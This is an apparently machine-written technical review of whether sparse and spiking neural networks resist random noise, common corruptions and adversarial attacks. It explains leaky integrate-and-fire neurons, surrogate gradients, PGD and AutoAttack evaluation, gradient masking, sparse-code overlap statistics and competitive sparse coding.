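# Whether sparse and spiking neural networks are robust to noise and adversarial attack

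## The claim, the networks and the tests

A conventional, dense neural network passes continuous numbers from layer to layer and does not limit how many units are active at once. A sparse network keeps only a small share of its units active for any one input. A spiking neural network (SNN) replaces the continuous numbers with binary pulses, or spikes, which its units send over a number of time steps. Researchers have claimed that both sparse and spiking networks resist disturbed inputs better than dense networks do. These inputs include adversarial examples, which someone has altered, within a stated limit, to make the network err.

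The claim grew out of neuroscience and neuromorphic computing, and originally had little to do with security. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild patches of natural photographs from as few active units as possible, and the units it learned resembled the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex. They took this as a sign that the brain represents an image with a few active cells out of a large repertoire. Neuromorphic computing is the design of chips that save energy by working mainly when a spike arrives. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) cites an SNN that used 0.66 millijoules to classify a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, compared with 111 for a conventional network. For a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, the SNN used 102 millijoules and the conventional network 1,035.

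The argument that spiking neural networks (SNNs) are robust came later than the argument that they save energy. *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues, 2020) reported that SNNs trained with spikes kept a few percentage points more accuracy than dense networks under most of the attacks it tested. Stronger attacks have since cast doubt on whether SNNs are more robust. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Bu, 2023) concluded that networks of the standard spiking neuron cannot provide strong enough security. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated SNN robustness, so much of the dispute is about how to measure it.

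### What is sparse

Some of the confusion comes from the word "sparse", which papers apply to several properties that need not occur together. A sparse code has sparse activations, meaning that few units respond to a given input and a different few respond to the next. In a network with sparse weights, training or pruning has set many connections to zero for every input. Such a network can lose nine tenths of its connections and still activate all its units. Gradients are sparse when the derivative of the loss, which measures the network's error, is zero for most pixels. An attacker who follows the derivative then has directions for only a few pixels. Spiking refers to the format of a neuron's output, and a spiking neuron that fires at every time step is not sparse.

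Sharmin and colleagues, in a single parenthesis, treat a lower spike rate as greater sparsity and greater sparsity as greater robustness. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) instead ties the resilience of some undefended SNNs to sparse input gradients. A code with few active units might discard part of a disturbance before it reaches the output, which would change the function the network computes. A sparse gradient might reflect such a change too, or it might only give the attack less information.

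### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most of the SNNs in this literature consist of leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons. Each neuron keeps a running total, its membrane potential V, and updates it at every time step:

V(t+1) = λV(t) + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is 1 if the i-th incoming neuron spiked at step t and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the weight of that connection, and λ is the leak factor, the fraction of the old total kept at each step. When V reaches a threshold V_th, the neuron spikes and resets V, either to zero or by subtracting V_th. If λ = 1, nothing leaks and the unit is a plain integrate-and-fire neuron.

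A small calculation shows why such a unit might or might not resist noise. Let λ be 0.9, the threshold 1 and the summed input a constant 0.40 per step. The potential rises from 0.40 to 0.76 to 1.08, so the neuron spikes at the third step. If a disturbance lowers the input to 0.37, the neuron still spikes at the third step and the output is unchanged. At 0.36, the potential reaches only 0.98 by the third step, and the spike is delayed to the fourth. The threshold can therefore remove the effect of one disturbance but amplify the effect of a slightly larger one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, argue on theoretical grounds that neurons close to their threshold are the key factor limiting the robustness of directly trained SNNs.

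The threshold also makes the neuron difficult to differentiate. Its output is H(V − V_th), where H is the Heaviside step function, which is 1 when its argument is zero or more and 0 otherwise. H is flat on both sides of the threshold and jumps at it, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute how a weight or a pixel affects the loss, multiplies derivatives along each path through the network, so a single zero makes that path's contribution zero.

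The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. As *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) describes it, the network uses the true step function in the forward pass and replaces the missing derivative with that of a smooth curve in the backward pass. *Learning While Inferring* (2026) still trains its networks this way. The surrogate is good enough for training, but it is the derivative of a function that the network does not compute, so an attacker who uses it gets an approximate gradient. Xu and colleagues found that the success of attacks on SNNs depends heavily on which curve the attacker picks.

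### Noise, corruptions and attacks

Random noise is a disturbance drawn without regard to the network, such as an independent Gaussian value added to each pixel. Common corruptions imitate problems that occur in ordinary use, such as blur, fog and image compression. A worst-case perturbation is the most damaging change that a stated limit allows.

Good results on noise are weak evidence of how a network performs in the worst case. A few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough to estimate average performance, but they are likely to miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries, which a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. It is safer to infer noise robustness from adversarial robustness, since adversarially robust models also tend to withstand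 random noise better.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance an attacker may put between the original input x and the altered input x′. Most papers measure this distance with either the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. The L0 count, the number of values changed, suits binary inputs. An ε can be interpreted only if its norm is given. For example, the customary L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255, but an attack that changes all 3,072 values in an image by that amount makes an L2 change of about 1.74.

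With f for the network, y for the true label and L for the loss, the attack is an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The permitted inputs form the ε-ball around x. Finding the exact maximum is usually intractable, so a practical attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, which a better attack may lower.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of any defence. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds examples on another model and tries them on the target. In a black-box attack, the attacker relies only on querying the target. Usage varies, and Sharmin and colleagues use "black-box" for transfer attacks from separately trained networks. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues regard tests without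 an adaptive attack as of very limited use, because existing attacks and their default settings were developed against older defences and may fail on a new one for incidental reasons.

### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest gradient attack. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, keeps only the signs, and moves each pixel by the whole budget:

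x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

FGSM would be the best possible L∞ attack if the loss were linear inside the ball. But the loss of a deep network curves, so the best direction at x may be wrong by the end of the step. Carlini and colleagues note that FGSM was originally a demonstration of the linearity of neural networks, and warn against relying on it alone.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. It starts at x or at a random point in the ball, computes the gradient there, and moves each pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign. It then projects the result back into the ball, which for L∞ means clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value, and repeats from the new point. Sharmin and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255. Carlini and colleagues say white-box attacks in a ball of that size generally need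 up to 100 or even 1,000 steps to converge, so the accuracy measured after seven might fall further with more steps.

PGD leaves the step size to the user, and a poor choice can make a weak network look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed Auto-PGD to remove the choice:

1. The first step size is 2ε, wide enough to cross the ball.
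2. Each update takes the projected gradient step with weight 0.75 and adds 0.25 of the previous move as momentum, with another projection at the end.
3. At set checkpoints (iterations 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on in a run of 100) the algorithm reviews its progress. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has stalled and the last checkpoint left the step size alone.
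4. After each halving the search restarts from the best point so far.

Auto-PGD's search begins broadly and narrows when progress slows. Croce and Hein combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients, and named the package AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. It is only a minimum test for an SNN, because its gradient attacks depend on the surrogate gradient the evaluator supplies.

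Some networks add a further obstacle: randomness. A Poisson encoder, for instance, turns an image into spikes by drawing a new random number for every pixel at every time step and emitting a spike if the pixel's brightness exceeds it. Two runs on the same image give two different gradients, and a step along either one partly follows chance. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over n runs before each step:

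g = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(fᵢ(x), y)

where fᵢ is the network with its i-th draw of randomness. The average works because the gradient of an expected loss equals the expected gradient, so more draws bring g closer to the direction that harms the network on average. The price is n times the computation.

The same optimisation can serve the defence. Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop and chooses the weights θ that minimise the loss on the worst inputs found:

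minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x′), y), with x′ in the ε-ball around x

In practice, a short run of PGD approximates the inner maximum. Adversarial training has the best record of any defence against later attacks, so an adversarially trained dense network is a harder and more informative baseline for a sparse or spiking network than an undefended dense network.

### Gradient masking

An attack can fail because no adversarial example lies within the budget, or because its gradients do not lead to the ones that exist. The second case is gradient masking, which *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines as a local gradient that does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Masking leaves the network as fragile as before, and an attacker with another way of finding those examples will still succeed.

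Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because an operation has no derivative. Stochastic gradients vary with randomness at test time. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. SNNs can have all three, because their step function has no useful derivative, their spike encoding can be random, and they are unrolled over many time steps. Of nine defences from one 2018 conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly; a defence that randomly dropped activations fell to 0% accuracy. For operations without a derivative, they substituted a smooth function on the backward pass only, as surrogate gradient training does.

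Dense networks can mask gradients too. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 model with outputs so large that the computed gradient was zero for nearly every pixel, which kept PGD from making progress. Dividing the outputs by a constant did not change the model's decisions, but it made the estimate of the model's robustness much more accurate.

Several signs point to masking:

- Black-box or transfer attacks do better than white-box ones. The white-box attacker has all that the others have and more, so this order suggests that the gradients are misleading.
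- More iterations keep helping, which means that the reported attack stopped too early. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports a defence with a claimed accuracy of 48%. A step three times as large cut it to 26%, 50 iterations to 20%, and 250 iterations to 10%, where it levelled off.
- Success does not reach 100% at very large budgets. An L∞ budget of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale lets an attacker turn any image solid grey, and no classifier can do better than guess from that.
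- A one-step attack beats an iterative one, or random sampling in the ball finds adversarial examples that gradients missed.

Passing such a checklist is not conclusive. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample to treating the signs as a sufficient test, and Carlini and colleagues say their own, longer checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient.

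### Comparing like with like

Papers mainly report results as robust accuracy or attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds, but papers differ on which inputs they attack. Suppose a network classifies 80% of undisturbed inputs correctly (its clean accuracy) and a paper reports an attack success rate of 75%. If the attack covered only the inputs that the network had classified correctly, robust accuracy is 20%. If the rate is the share of all test inputs misclassified under attack, robust accuracy is 25%. This five-point difference is as large as many of the advantages claimed for SNNs.

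Clean accuracy also has to be comparable. A classifier that gives the same answer to every image is immune to all attacks, but it is right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. Any defence that makes a network less responsive to its input trades accuracy for robustness in the same way, to a lesser degree.

Running the same attack on two networks can still test them unequally. PGD follows the exact gradient in a dense network but a substitute gradient in a spiking one, so identical settings can produce a strong attack on the first and a weak attack on the second. Sharmin and colleagues acknowledged that the strength of their white-box attacks varied between the two kinds of network. Each network therefore has to be tested with the strongest attack available against it, within the same norm and budget. Every proposed source of robustness should be judged by whether its advantage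 over a dense network persists under an adaptive attack, at comparable clean accuracy.

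## Random noise and chosen noise in sparse codes

The mathematical case for sparse codes rests on how little unrelated codes overlap. A sparse code represents an input as a row of n bits, of which a small number, a, are active (set to 1). An input matches a known pattern if its row shares at least θ active bits with the row stored for that pattern. If θ is well below a, noise can switch off several active bits without breaking the match. A low θ also lets in rows that belong to other patterns, but this seldom happens by chance because unrelated sparse rows share so few active bits.

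### How often chance confuses two codes

Suppose the second row is a random draw from all rows with a active bits. The number of shared bits then follows the hypergeometric distribution, and the probability of a false match is

P(overlap ≥ θ) = Σ C(a, b) · C(n − a, a − b) / C(n, a), summed over b from θ to a

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first factor counts the ways to choose the b shared bits. The second counts the ways to place the other a − b active bits where the stored row has zeros. The denominator counts all possible rows.

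Suppose each row has n = 1,000 bits, of which a = 20 are active, and two rows match if they share at least θ = 10 active bits. Two random rows share 0.4 active bits on average, and the probability that they match is about one in 8.5 trillion. Yet a row that has lost half its active bits still matches the original. Even with a million stored patterns, the chance that a random row matches any of them is at most about one in 8.5 million.

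A sparse code also needs enough active bits to tell patterns apart this reliably. *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) works through cases with 1,024 bits in which a match needs half the active bits. The false-match probability is one in 14,587 with four active bits and below one in 10¹³ with 20, even though the code with 20 is less sparse.

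The formula also assumes that all rows are equally likely. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, point out that error rates rise as the distribution becomes less uniform. If a system mostly sees ten inputs, its error rate can be around 10% however many bits it has. Learned codes are not uniform either, because similar images share features and therefore active units. With continuous values, a single shared unit can also produce a match if one value is very large compared with θ.

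### When an adversary picks the bits

In the example with 20 active bits, deleting 11 of them leaves nine, and the match fails. If noise flips 11 of the 1,000 positions at random, the match fails only if all 11 land on active bits, which has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²¹. An adversary who knows the code can delete 11 active bits directly.

A dense code with 500 active bits needs a higher threshold. Two such random rows share 250 bits on average, so θ = 250 would accept about half of all unrelated rows. A threshold of 375 is halfway between the chance level and a perfect match, and θ = 10 is nearly halfway for the sparse code. The table compares the two codes.

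| | 20 active bits, θ = 10 | 500 active bits, θ = 375 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a false match with a random row | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ | about 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| Random flips that break a match, on average | 550 | 252 |
| Chosen deletions that break a match | 11 | 126 |
| Chosen additions that turn a typical unrelated row into a false match | 10 | 125 |

The sparse code withstands random flips at more than twice as many positions as the dense code, because most of the flips hit bits that were already zero. But it withstands less than a tenth as many changes chosen by an adversary. If a of the n bits are active and the match threshold is halfway between chance and a perfect match, the adversary needs to delete about (a − a²/n)/2 active bits. This number is largest when half the bits are active.

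The dense code also has the lower rate of false matches, which seems to contradict Ahmad and Scheinkman's simulations. They stored a row with 24 active bits, set θ = 12 and compared random rows with it. The match rate fell exponentially with n for sparse test rows but stayed high for rows with half their bits active. A half-active row shares 12 of the 24 bits on average, which equals the threshold, so it matches about 58% of the time however large n is. The simulations therefore show that dense codes need a higher threshold, not that chance inevitably confuses them.

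An attacker on an image classifier changes pixels and cannot edit the code directly. Making 11 deletions may require a large change to the image if switching off even one unit does, but a small change is enough if it switches many units at once. The size of the change needed depends on the layers that compute the code, and the overlap formula does not measure it.

### The linear case

A linear classifier assigns a class by the sign of w·x + b, and a disturbance δ shifts this value by w·δ. If every pixel value changes by ε with a random sign, most of the effects cancel, and the standard deviation of the shift is ε‖w‖₂. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can choose the signs so that every pixel change shifts the output in the same direction. The total shift is then ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an L2 budget, the best attack moves the image along w, and the shift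 is the budget times ‖w‖₂.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, scaled here from 0 to 1. One classifier might have 3,072 weights of ±0.01, which gives an L2 norm of 0.554. Another might have 100 weights of ±0.055 and zeros elsewhere, which gives almost the same norm, 0.550.

| Disturbance | Output shift, 3,072 weights | Output shift, 100 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255, random signs (standard deviation) | 0.017 | 0.017 |
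| Worst case, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Worst case, L2 budget of 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Worst case, ten values change by up to 1 each | 0.10 | 0.55 |

If an image lies 0.1 from the decision boundary, noise with random signs changes the decision of either the 100-weight or the 3,072-weight classifier only a few times in a billion draws. The L∞ attack changes both decisions. If the image lies 0.5 from the boundary, the attack changes only the decision of the 3,072-weight classifier.

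Sparse weights therefore protect against L∞ attacks, and in a linear model a better search for adversarial examples can't remove that protection. The protection disappears under an L2 budget, and sparse weights become a weakness when the attacker can change a few values by a large amount, as with the deleted bits. The full gain also requires the 100 chosen pixels to separate the classes as well as all 3,072 do. If they don't, images lie closer to the boundary and some of the gain is lost.

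A network with sparse activations can still have dense weights over the pixels. If even one active unit has nonzero weights on all 3,072 input values, every pixel affects the output. Extending the L∞ advantage to a sparse code requires showing that the active units together depend on few pixels, or only weakly on the pixels.

The gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to chosen noise grows with the size of the input. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier tolerates more random noise than adversarial perturbation, by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input values and both are measured in L2 distance. If random noise is allowed to cause errors 1% of the time, the theorem's lower bound on this factor is 17 for d = 3,072. The bound does not depend on how sparse the weights are.

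*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) derives bounds for nonlinear classifiers that depend on how sharply the decision boundary curves. Classifiers whose boundaries curve little are robust to random noise, even where worst-case perturbations succeed. The paper also covers a semi-random case, where an attacker picks the worst direction inside a randomly chosen subspace. For a linear classifier, this attacker achieves roughly √(m/d) of the full worst-case shift, where m is the dimension of the subspace and d is the dimension of the input. With 31 of 3,072 dimensions, that is about a tenth.

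### Ahmad and Scheinkman's noise tests

Ahmad and Scheinkman built image and speech classifiers to take advantage of the overlap argument. Each sparse layer kept only its k largest outputs and set the rest to zero. The fully connected hidden layer also had sparse weights, with 30% of the possible connections present in the MNIST networks. A rule called boosting favoured units that had been inactive for some time, which spread activity over the whole layer and brought the codes closer to the uniform distribution that the formula assumes.

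For the MNIST test, they set 0 to 50% of the pixels to a value near white, in steps of five percentage points, and counted correct answers across all 11 levels, out of a possible 110,000. The table converts their counts to average accuracy.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy over 11 noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, one convolutional layer | 99.14% | 67.8% |
| Dense, two convolutional layers | 99.31% | 88.2% |
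| Sparse, one convolutional layer | 98.41% | 91.2% |
| Sparse, two convolutional layers | 99.09% | 94.3% |

With two convolutional layers, the sparse network was 0.2 points less accurate than the dense one on clean inputs but six points more accurate under noise, a difference well outside the variation over ten random seeds. Adding the second convolutional layer raised the dense network's accuracy under noise by 20 points, so sparsity was not the only influence on noise robustness.

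Ahmad and Scheinkman added white noise to recordings of spoken digits from the Google Speech Commands dataset. Over all noise levels, the sparse network gave 11,233 correct answers and the best dense network gave 8,730. The sparse network was also about as accurate as the dense one on clean recordings (96.65% and 96.37%), which makes this the better of the two pieces of evidence.

Ahmad and Scheinkman also swapped individual sparse parts for dense ones and concluded that sparsity helps at any level, but one of their variants contradicts this. It had sparse convolutional outputs and a hidden layer with dense outputs and only 30% of its weights, and it averaged 64.2% under noise, below both dense networks. The same network with all the hidden layer's weights averaged 93.0%, so sparse weights were harmful here without sparse outputs in that layer.

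Later evidence on sparse weights is also mixed. *The Role Of Biology In Deep Learning* (Bain, 2022) applied the same type of pixel noise to pruned networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found no consistent benefit. *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a benefit on average under heavy Gaussian noise, though not in some games.

The networks also match the theory only loosely. In the binary example, 2% of the bits are active, but in the sparse MNIST network with two convolutional layers, the active share ranged from about 9% to 29%. Ahmad and Scheinkman tested only random noise, so their results don't show how the networks perform when someone chooses which pixels to change.

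### Noise and common corruptions in later networks

Whitened pixels are only one type of noise. The standard benchmark, by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, includes Gaussian noise and two further types, which *ConwayNet* (2026) defines for pixel values between 0 and 1:

- Shot noise replaces each value with a scaled random count from a Poisson distribution, as in a photograph taken with too little light.
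- Impulse noise sets a fraction c of the values to 0 or 1, with equal probability.

The lightest Gaussian noise in *ConwayNet* has a standard deviation of 0.08, two and a half times the usual adversarial budget of 8/255. The benchmark's CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C datasets also contain the other common corruptions, each at five levels of severity.

*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) compares sparse activations with a dense control on a language task. It divides the units of T5-base, a transformer language model, into 96 groups called experts and activates only 20, 40, 60 or 80 of them. The model classified the sentiment of sentences with swapped words or typing errors. With 40 experts active, it lost less accuracy to noise than the dense model and was also more accurate on the noisy sentences. This advantage is specific to intermediate sparsity, with 42% of the experts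 active, far from the 2% of the binary example.

A dense network used as a control may itself have sparse activations. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, found that ordinary training leaves on average only 3.0% of the units in T5-base's feed-forward layers active, and 6.3% in a vision transformer. They also report that keeping only the k largest activations, which adds sparsity to an already sparse network, made transformers more robust to corrupted inputs. *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations* (2022) reports that its network was more robust to noise on CIFAR-10 than a standard network of the same architecture, without training on noisy images.

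Spiking networks have a weaker record, and their results depend on the type of noise. In *Threshold Modulation for Online Test-Time Adaptation of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), one unadapted SNN averaged a 48.0% error rate at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, with rates from 11.8% to 78.0% depending on the corruption type. The ranking of two SNNs can also change with the noise level. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) compares training methods on CIFAR-100 with black and white specks added to the images. Its method was 0.36 points behind a rival under light noise and 0.91 points ahead under heavy noise. In *Latency Coding for Efficient and Low-Latency Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), carrying information in the timing of spikes rather than their rate reduced the corruption error on CIFAR-10-C by 0.6%, but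 it helped on only just over half of the corruption types.

The choice of neuron can greatly affect robustness to noise. *A Brain-Inspired Gating Mechanism Unlocks Robust Computation in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) tested networks trained on clean recordings of spoken digits. Under additive noise, a network of spiking neurons with an adaptive gate had 95.34% accuracy, compared with about 47% for standard LIF neurons. The gated network also did better under noise than two conventional recurrent networks, though it had the highest accuracy on clean recordings too. Since LIF neurons also spike, spiking alone can't explain the gated network's advantage.

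*Burst Spiking Neural Networks* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between spiking and dense networks, using matching architectures trained only on clean images. The paper's own spiking network differs from a standard one in that a neuron can emit up to four spikes in a time step and a penalty during training keeps the weights small.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corrupted images |
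|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Dense | 95.84% | 84.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard LIF | 95.04% | 82.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | Burst spiking | 96.25% | 85.95% |
| ImageNet, 18 layers | Dense | 69.76% | 34.41% |
| ImageNet, 18 layers | Dense, activations rounded to 8 bits | 68.05% | 30.07% |
| ImageNet, 18 layers | Earlier spiking design (SEW) | 63.18% | 24.34% |
| ImageNet, 18 layers | Burst spiking | 69.92% | 31.58% |

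On CIFAR-10, the burst network scored 1.2 points higher than the dense one on corrupted images and 0.4 points higher on clean images. Zhang and colleagues report how results vary across corruption types but not across repeated training runs, so it is unclear whether such a small lead would recur. The standard LIF network scored lower than the dense network on both corrupted and clean images.

ImageNet is the better test because the burst and dense networks had almost equal accuracy on clean images. On corrupted images, the burst network was 2.8 points less accurate on average and less accurate at each of the five severities. Its training had started from the trained weights of an earlier spiking network, so a poor start is unlikely to explain the gap. With 34 layers, the burst network was 0.9 points behind the dense one on clean images and 3.4 points behind on corrupted ones. These averages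 may not hold for every type of corruption, but they are evidence against a general advantage of spiking under natural corruption.

Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to the spike threshold. They found that Gaussian noise switched neurons between active and inactive much less often in the dense network than in the network with binary spikes. In the binary network, the switching rate increased from layer to layer as the noise grew stronger. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, where a slightly weaker input delayed a spike by a whole time step. Coarse activations seem to be harmful even without spikes, since rounding to 8 bits lowered the dense network's accuracy by 1.7 points on clean images and 4.3 on corrupted ones. When Zhang and colleagues limited their own neurons to one spike per time step, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.95% to 84.84%, almost the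 same as the dense network's 84.71%.

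## Sparse coding by optimisation and competition between units

The sparse networks in Ahmad and Scheinkman's noise tests calculate each unit's response separately and then discard the weak ones. Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field applied to natural photographs, chooses the active units jointly by solving an optimisation problem. A unit's response therefore depends on whether other units already account for the same part of the input. This can keep a unit silent under a disturbance that would otherwise activate it. Sparse coding also lets us calculate how far an input must move before the set of active units changes, which the overlap formula could not do.

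### The objective and the algorithm

A sparse coding model has a dictionary D, a matrix whose columns, the atoms, are features of length 1. To encode an input x, the model looks for the coefficients a that minimise

½‖x − Da‖₂² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term measures how badly the weighted sum of atoms, Da, reconstructs the input. The second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, multiplied by a penalty weight λ (unrelated to the leak factor of a spiking neuron). Dictionaries often have more atoms than the input has values, so many combinations reproduce the same input, and the penalty favours those with few active atoms. Raising λ makes the code sparser and the reconstruction worse.

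The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Christopher Rozell and colleagues introduced in 2008, solves this problem with a layer of interacting units, one for each atom. Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke (2026), in *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2*, implement it on a neuromorphic chip. Without the convolutions, their procedure is as follows:

1. Each unit computes its drive, bᵢ = dᵢ·x, which measures how well its atom dᵢ matches the input. The drive stays fixed from then on.
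2. Each unit updates an internal state with step size h: uᵢ ← (1 − h)uᵢ + h(bᵢ − Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)aⱼ), where the sum runs over all other units j. The more two atoms overlap, the more strongly their units inhibit each other.
3. The state passes through a soft threshold. If |uᵢ| is at most λ, the output aᵢ is zero. Otherwise the output is the state moved towards zero by λ.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the outputs settle. Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke allow 1,000 iterations.

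The leaking state and the threshold resemble those of the LIF neuron, but the outputs are graded numbers and the units do not reset.

The number of iterations matters because a run that stops early computes a different function from the one the theory describes. *WARP-LCA* (Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues, 2024) compared the usual method of starting all states at zero with starting them at values predicted by a trained network. After 100 iterations on CIFAR-10, the zero start gave an average of 3,465 nonzero coefficients per image, while the predicted start gave 2,209 and half the reconstruction error. The objective is convex, so both runs should approach the same minimum value, and the run from zero was evidently still far from it.

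### What competition does to a small perturbation

Suppose a two-dimensional input space has two atoms, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose overlap d₁·d₂ is 0.6. If the input is exactly the first atom, x = (1, 0), the drives are 1 and 0.6. A feedforward layer that applies the threshold λ = 0.2 to these drives gives outputs of 0.8 and 0.4, so the second unit responds half as strongly as the first even though its feature is absent.

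In the LCA, the second unit also becomes active at first. With h = 0.5, its output peaks at 0.16 on the second iteration. As the first unit's output grows, it inhibits the second unit, which is silent by the seventh iteration. Once the network settles, the first unit's output is 0.8 and the second unit's state is 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12, which is 0.08 below the threshold.

Now add a perturbation of size δ at right angles to d₁, so that x = (1, δ).

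| δ | Feedforward outputs | LCA outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.80, 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.80, 0.44 | 0.80, 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.80, 0.48 | 0.80, 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.80, 0.56 | 0.725, 0.125 |
| 0.40 | 0.80, 0.72 | 0.575, 0.375 |

Up to δ = 0.10, competition removes the perturbation completely, while the feedforward layer passes it on. A higher feedforward threshold could also silence the second unit, but it would have to exceed 0.6 even without a perturbation, and a threshold that high would also silence weak features that are present.

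The perturbation does not change the LCA's output until δ exceeds 0.10, when the second atom becomes active. The LCA then amplifies the perturbation and is more sensitive to it than the feedforward layer. The second unit's output rises by 1.25 for each unit of δ, compared with 0.8 in the feedforward layer, and the first unit's output falls by 0.75. Together, the two outputs change 1.8 times as fast as the feedforward code.

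Whether this helps a classifier depends on where the decision boundary lies. Suppose the classifier picks the class with the larger output. In the feedforward layer, the outputs are equal when the two drives are equal. The same is true of the LCA, because two active units inhibit each other symmetrically, so competition does not move the boundary. The nearest input with equal drives is (0.8, 0.4), at an L2 distance of about 0.45 from the original.

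Competition does, however, change what a gradient attack finds. An attacker who wants to raise the second output above the first needs the gradient of a₂ − a₁. In the feedforward layer this gradient is d₂ − d₁, which leads straight to the boundary. In the LCA, the second output stays at zero near the original input, so the gradient is −d₁. Following this gradient dims the first feature without activating the second unit, whose state remains at 0.12 along the path. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attack breaks the feedforward layer and fails on the LCA, even though the same adversarial examples exist for both.

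An adaptive attacker can easily find the right direction in this case, either by using the feedforward derivative on the backward pass or by starting from a random point at which the second unit is already active. A trained classifier could weight the outputs differently and gain real robustness from competition, but a failed gradient attack would not be enough to prove it.

### Bounds from coherence and the encoder gap

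Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, derived a robustness guarantee for a model that computes the exact minimiser of the objective and passes it to a linear classifier. The guarantee covers any perturbation v with an L2 length of at most ν, regardless of the attack used to produce it. It depends on how far inactive atoms are from becoming active, how much the atoms overlap and how clearly the classifier separates the classes.

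The encoder gap measures how far the inactive atoms are from activating. Each atom has a margin λ − |dᵢ·(x − Da)|, where x − Da is the part of the input that the code leaves unexplained. The margin is zero for active atoms, and for inactive atoms it is the amount by which they fall short of the threshold λ. The encoder gap τₛ is the (s + 1)-th smallest margin, so all but s atoms have a margin of at least τₛ.

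In the two-atom example, the values are 0 and 0.08, so τ₁ = 0.08. Sulam and colleagues require τₛ to exceed 2ν, since a perturbation can change both the input and its reconstruction by up to ν. This guarantees that the second unit stays inactive for perturbations smaller than 0.04. The guarantee is conservative, since the smallest perturbation that activates the unit is 0.10.

For the overlap between atoms, they use the restricted isometry constant ηₛ. It is the smallest number for which every combination z of at most s atoms satisfies

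(1 − ηₛ)‖z‖₂² ≤ ‖Dz‖₂² ≤ (1 + ηₛ)‖z‖₂²

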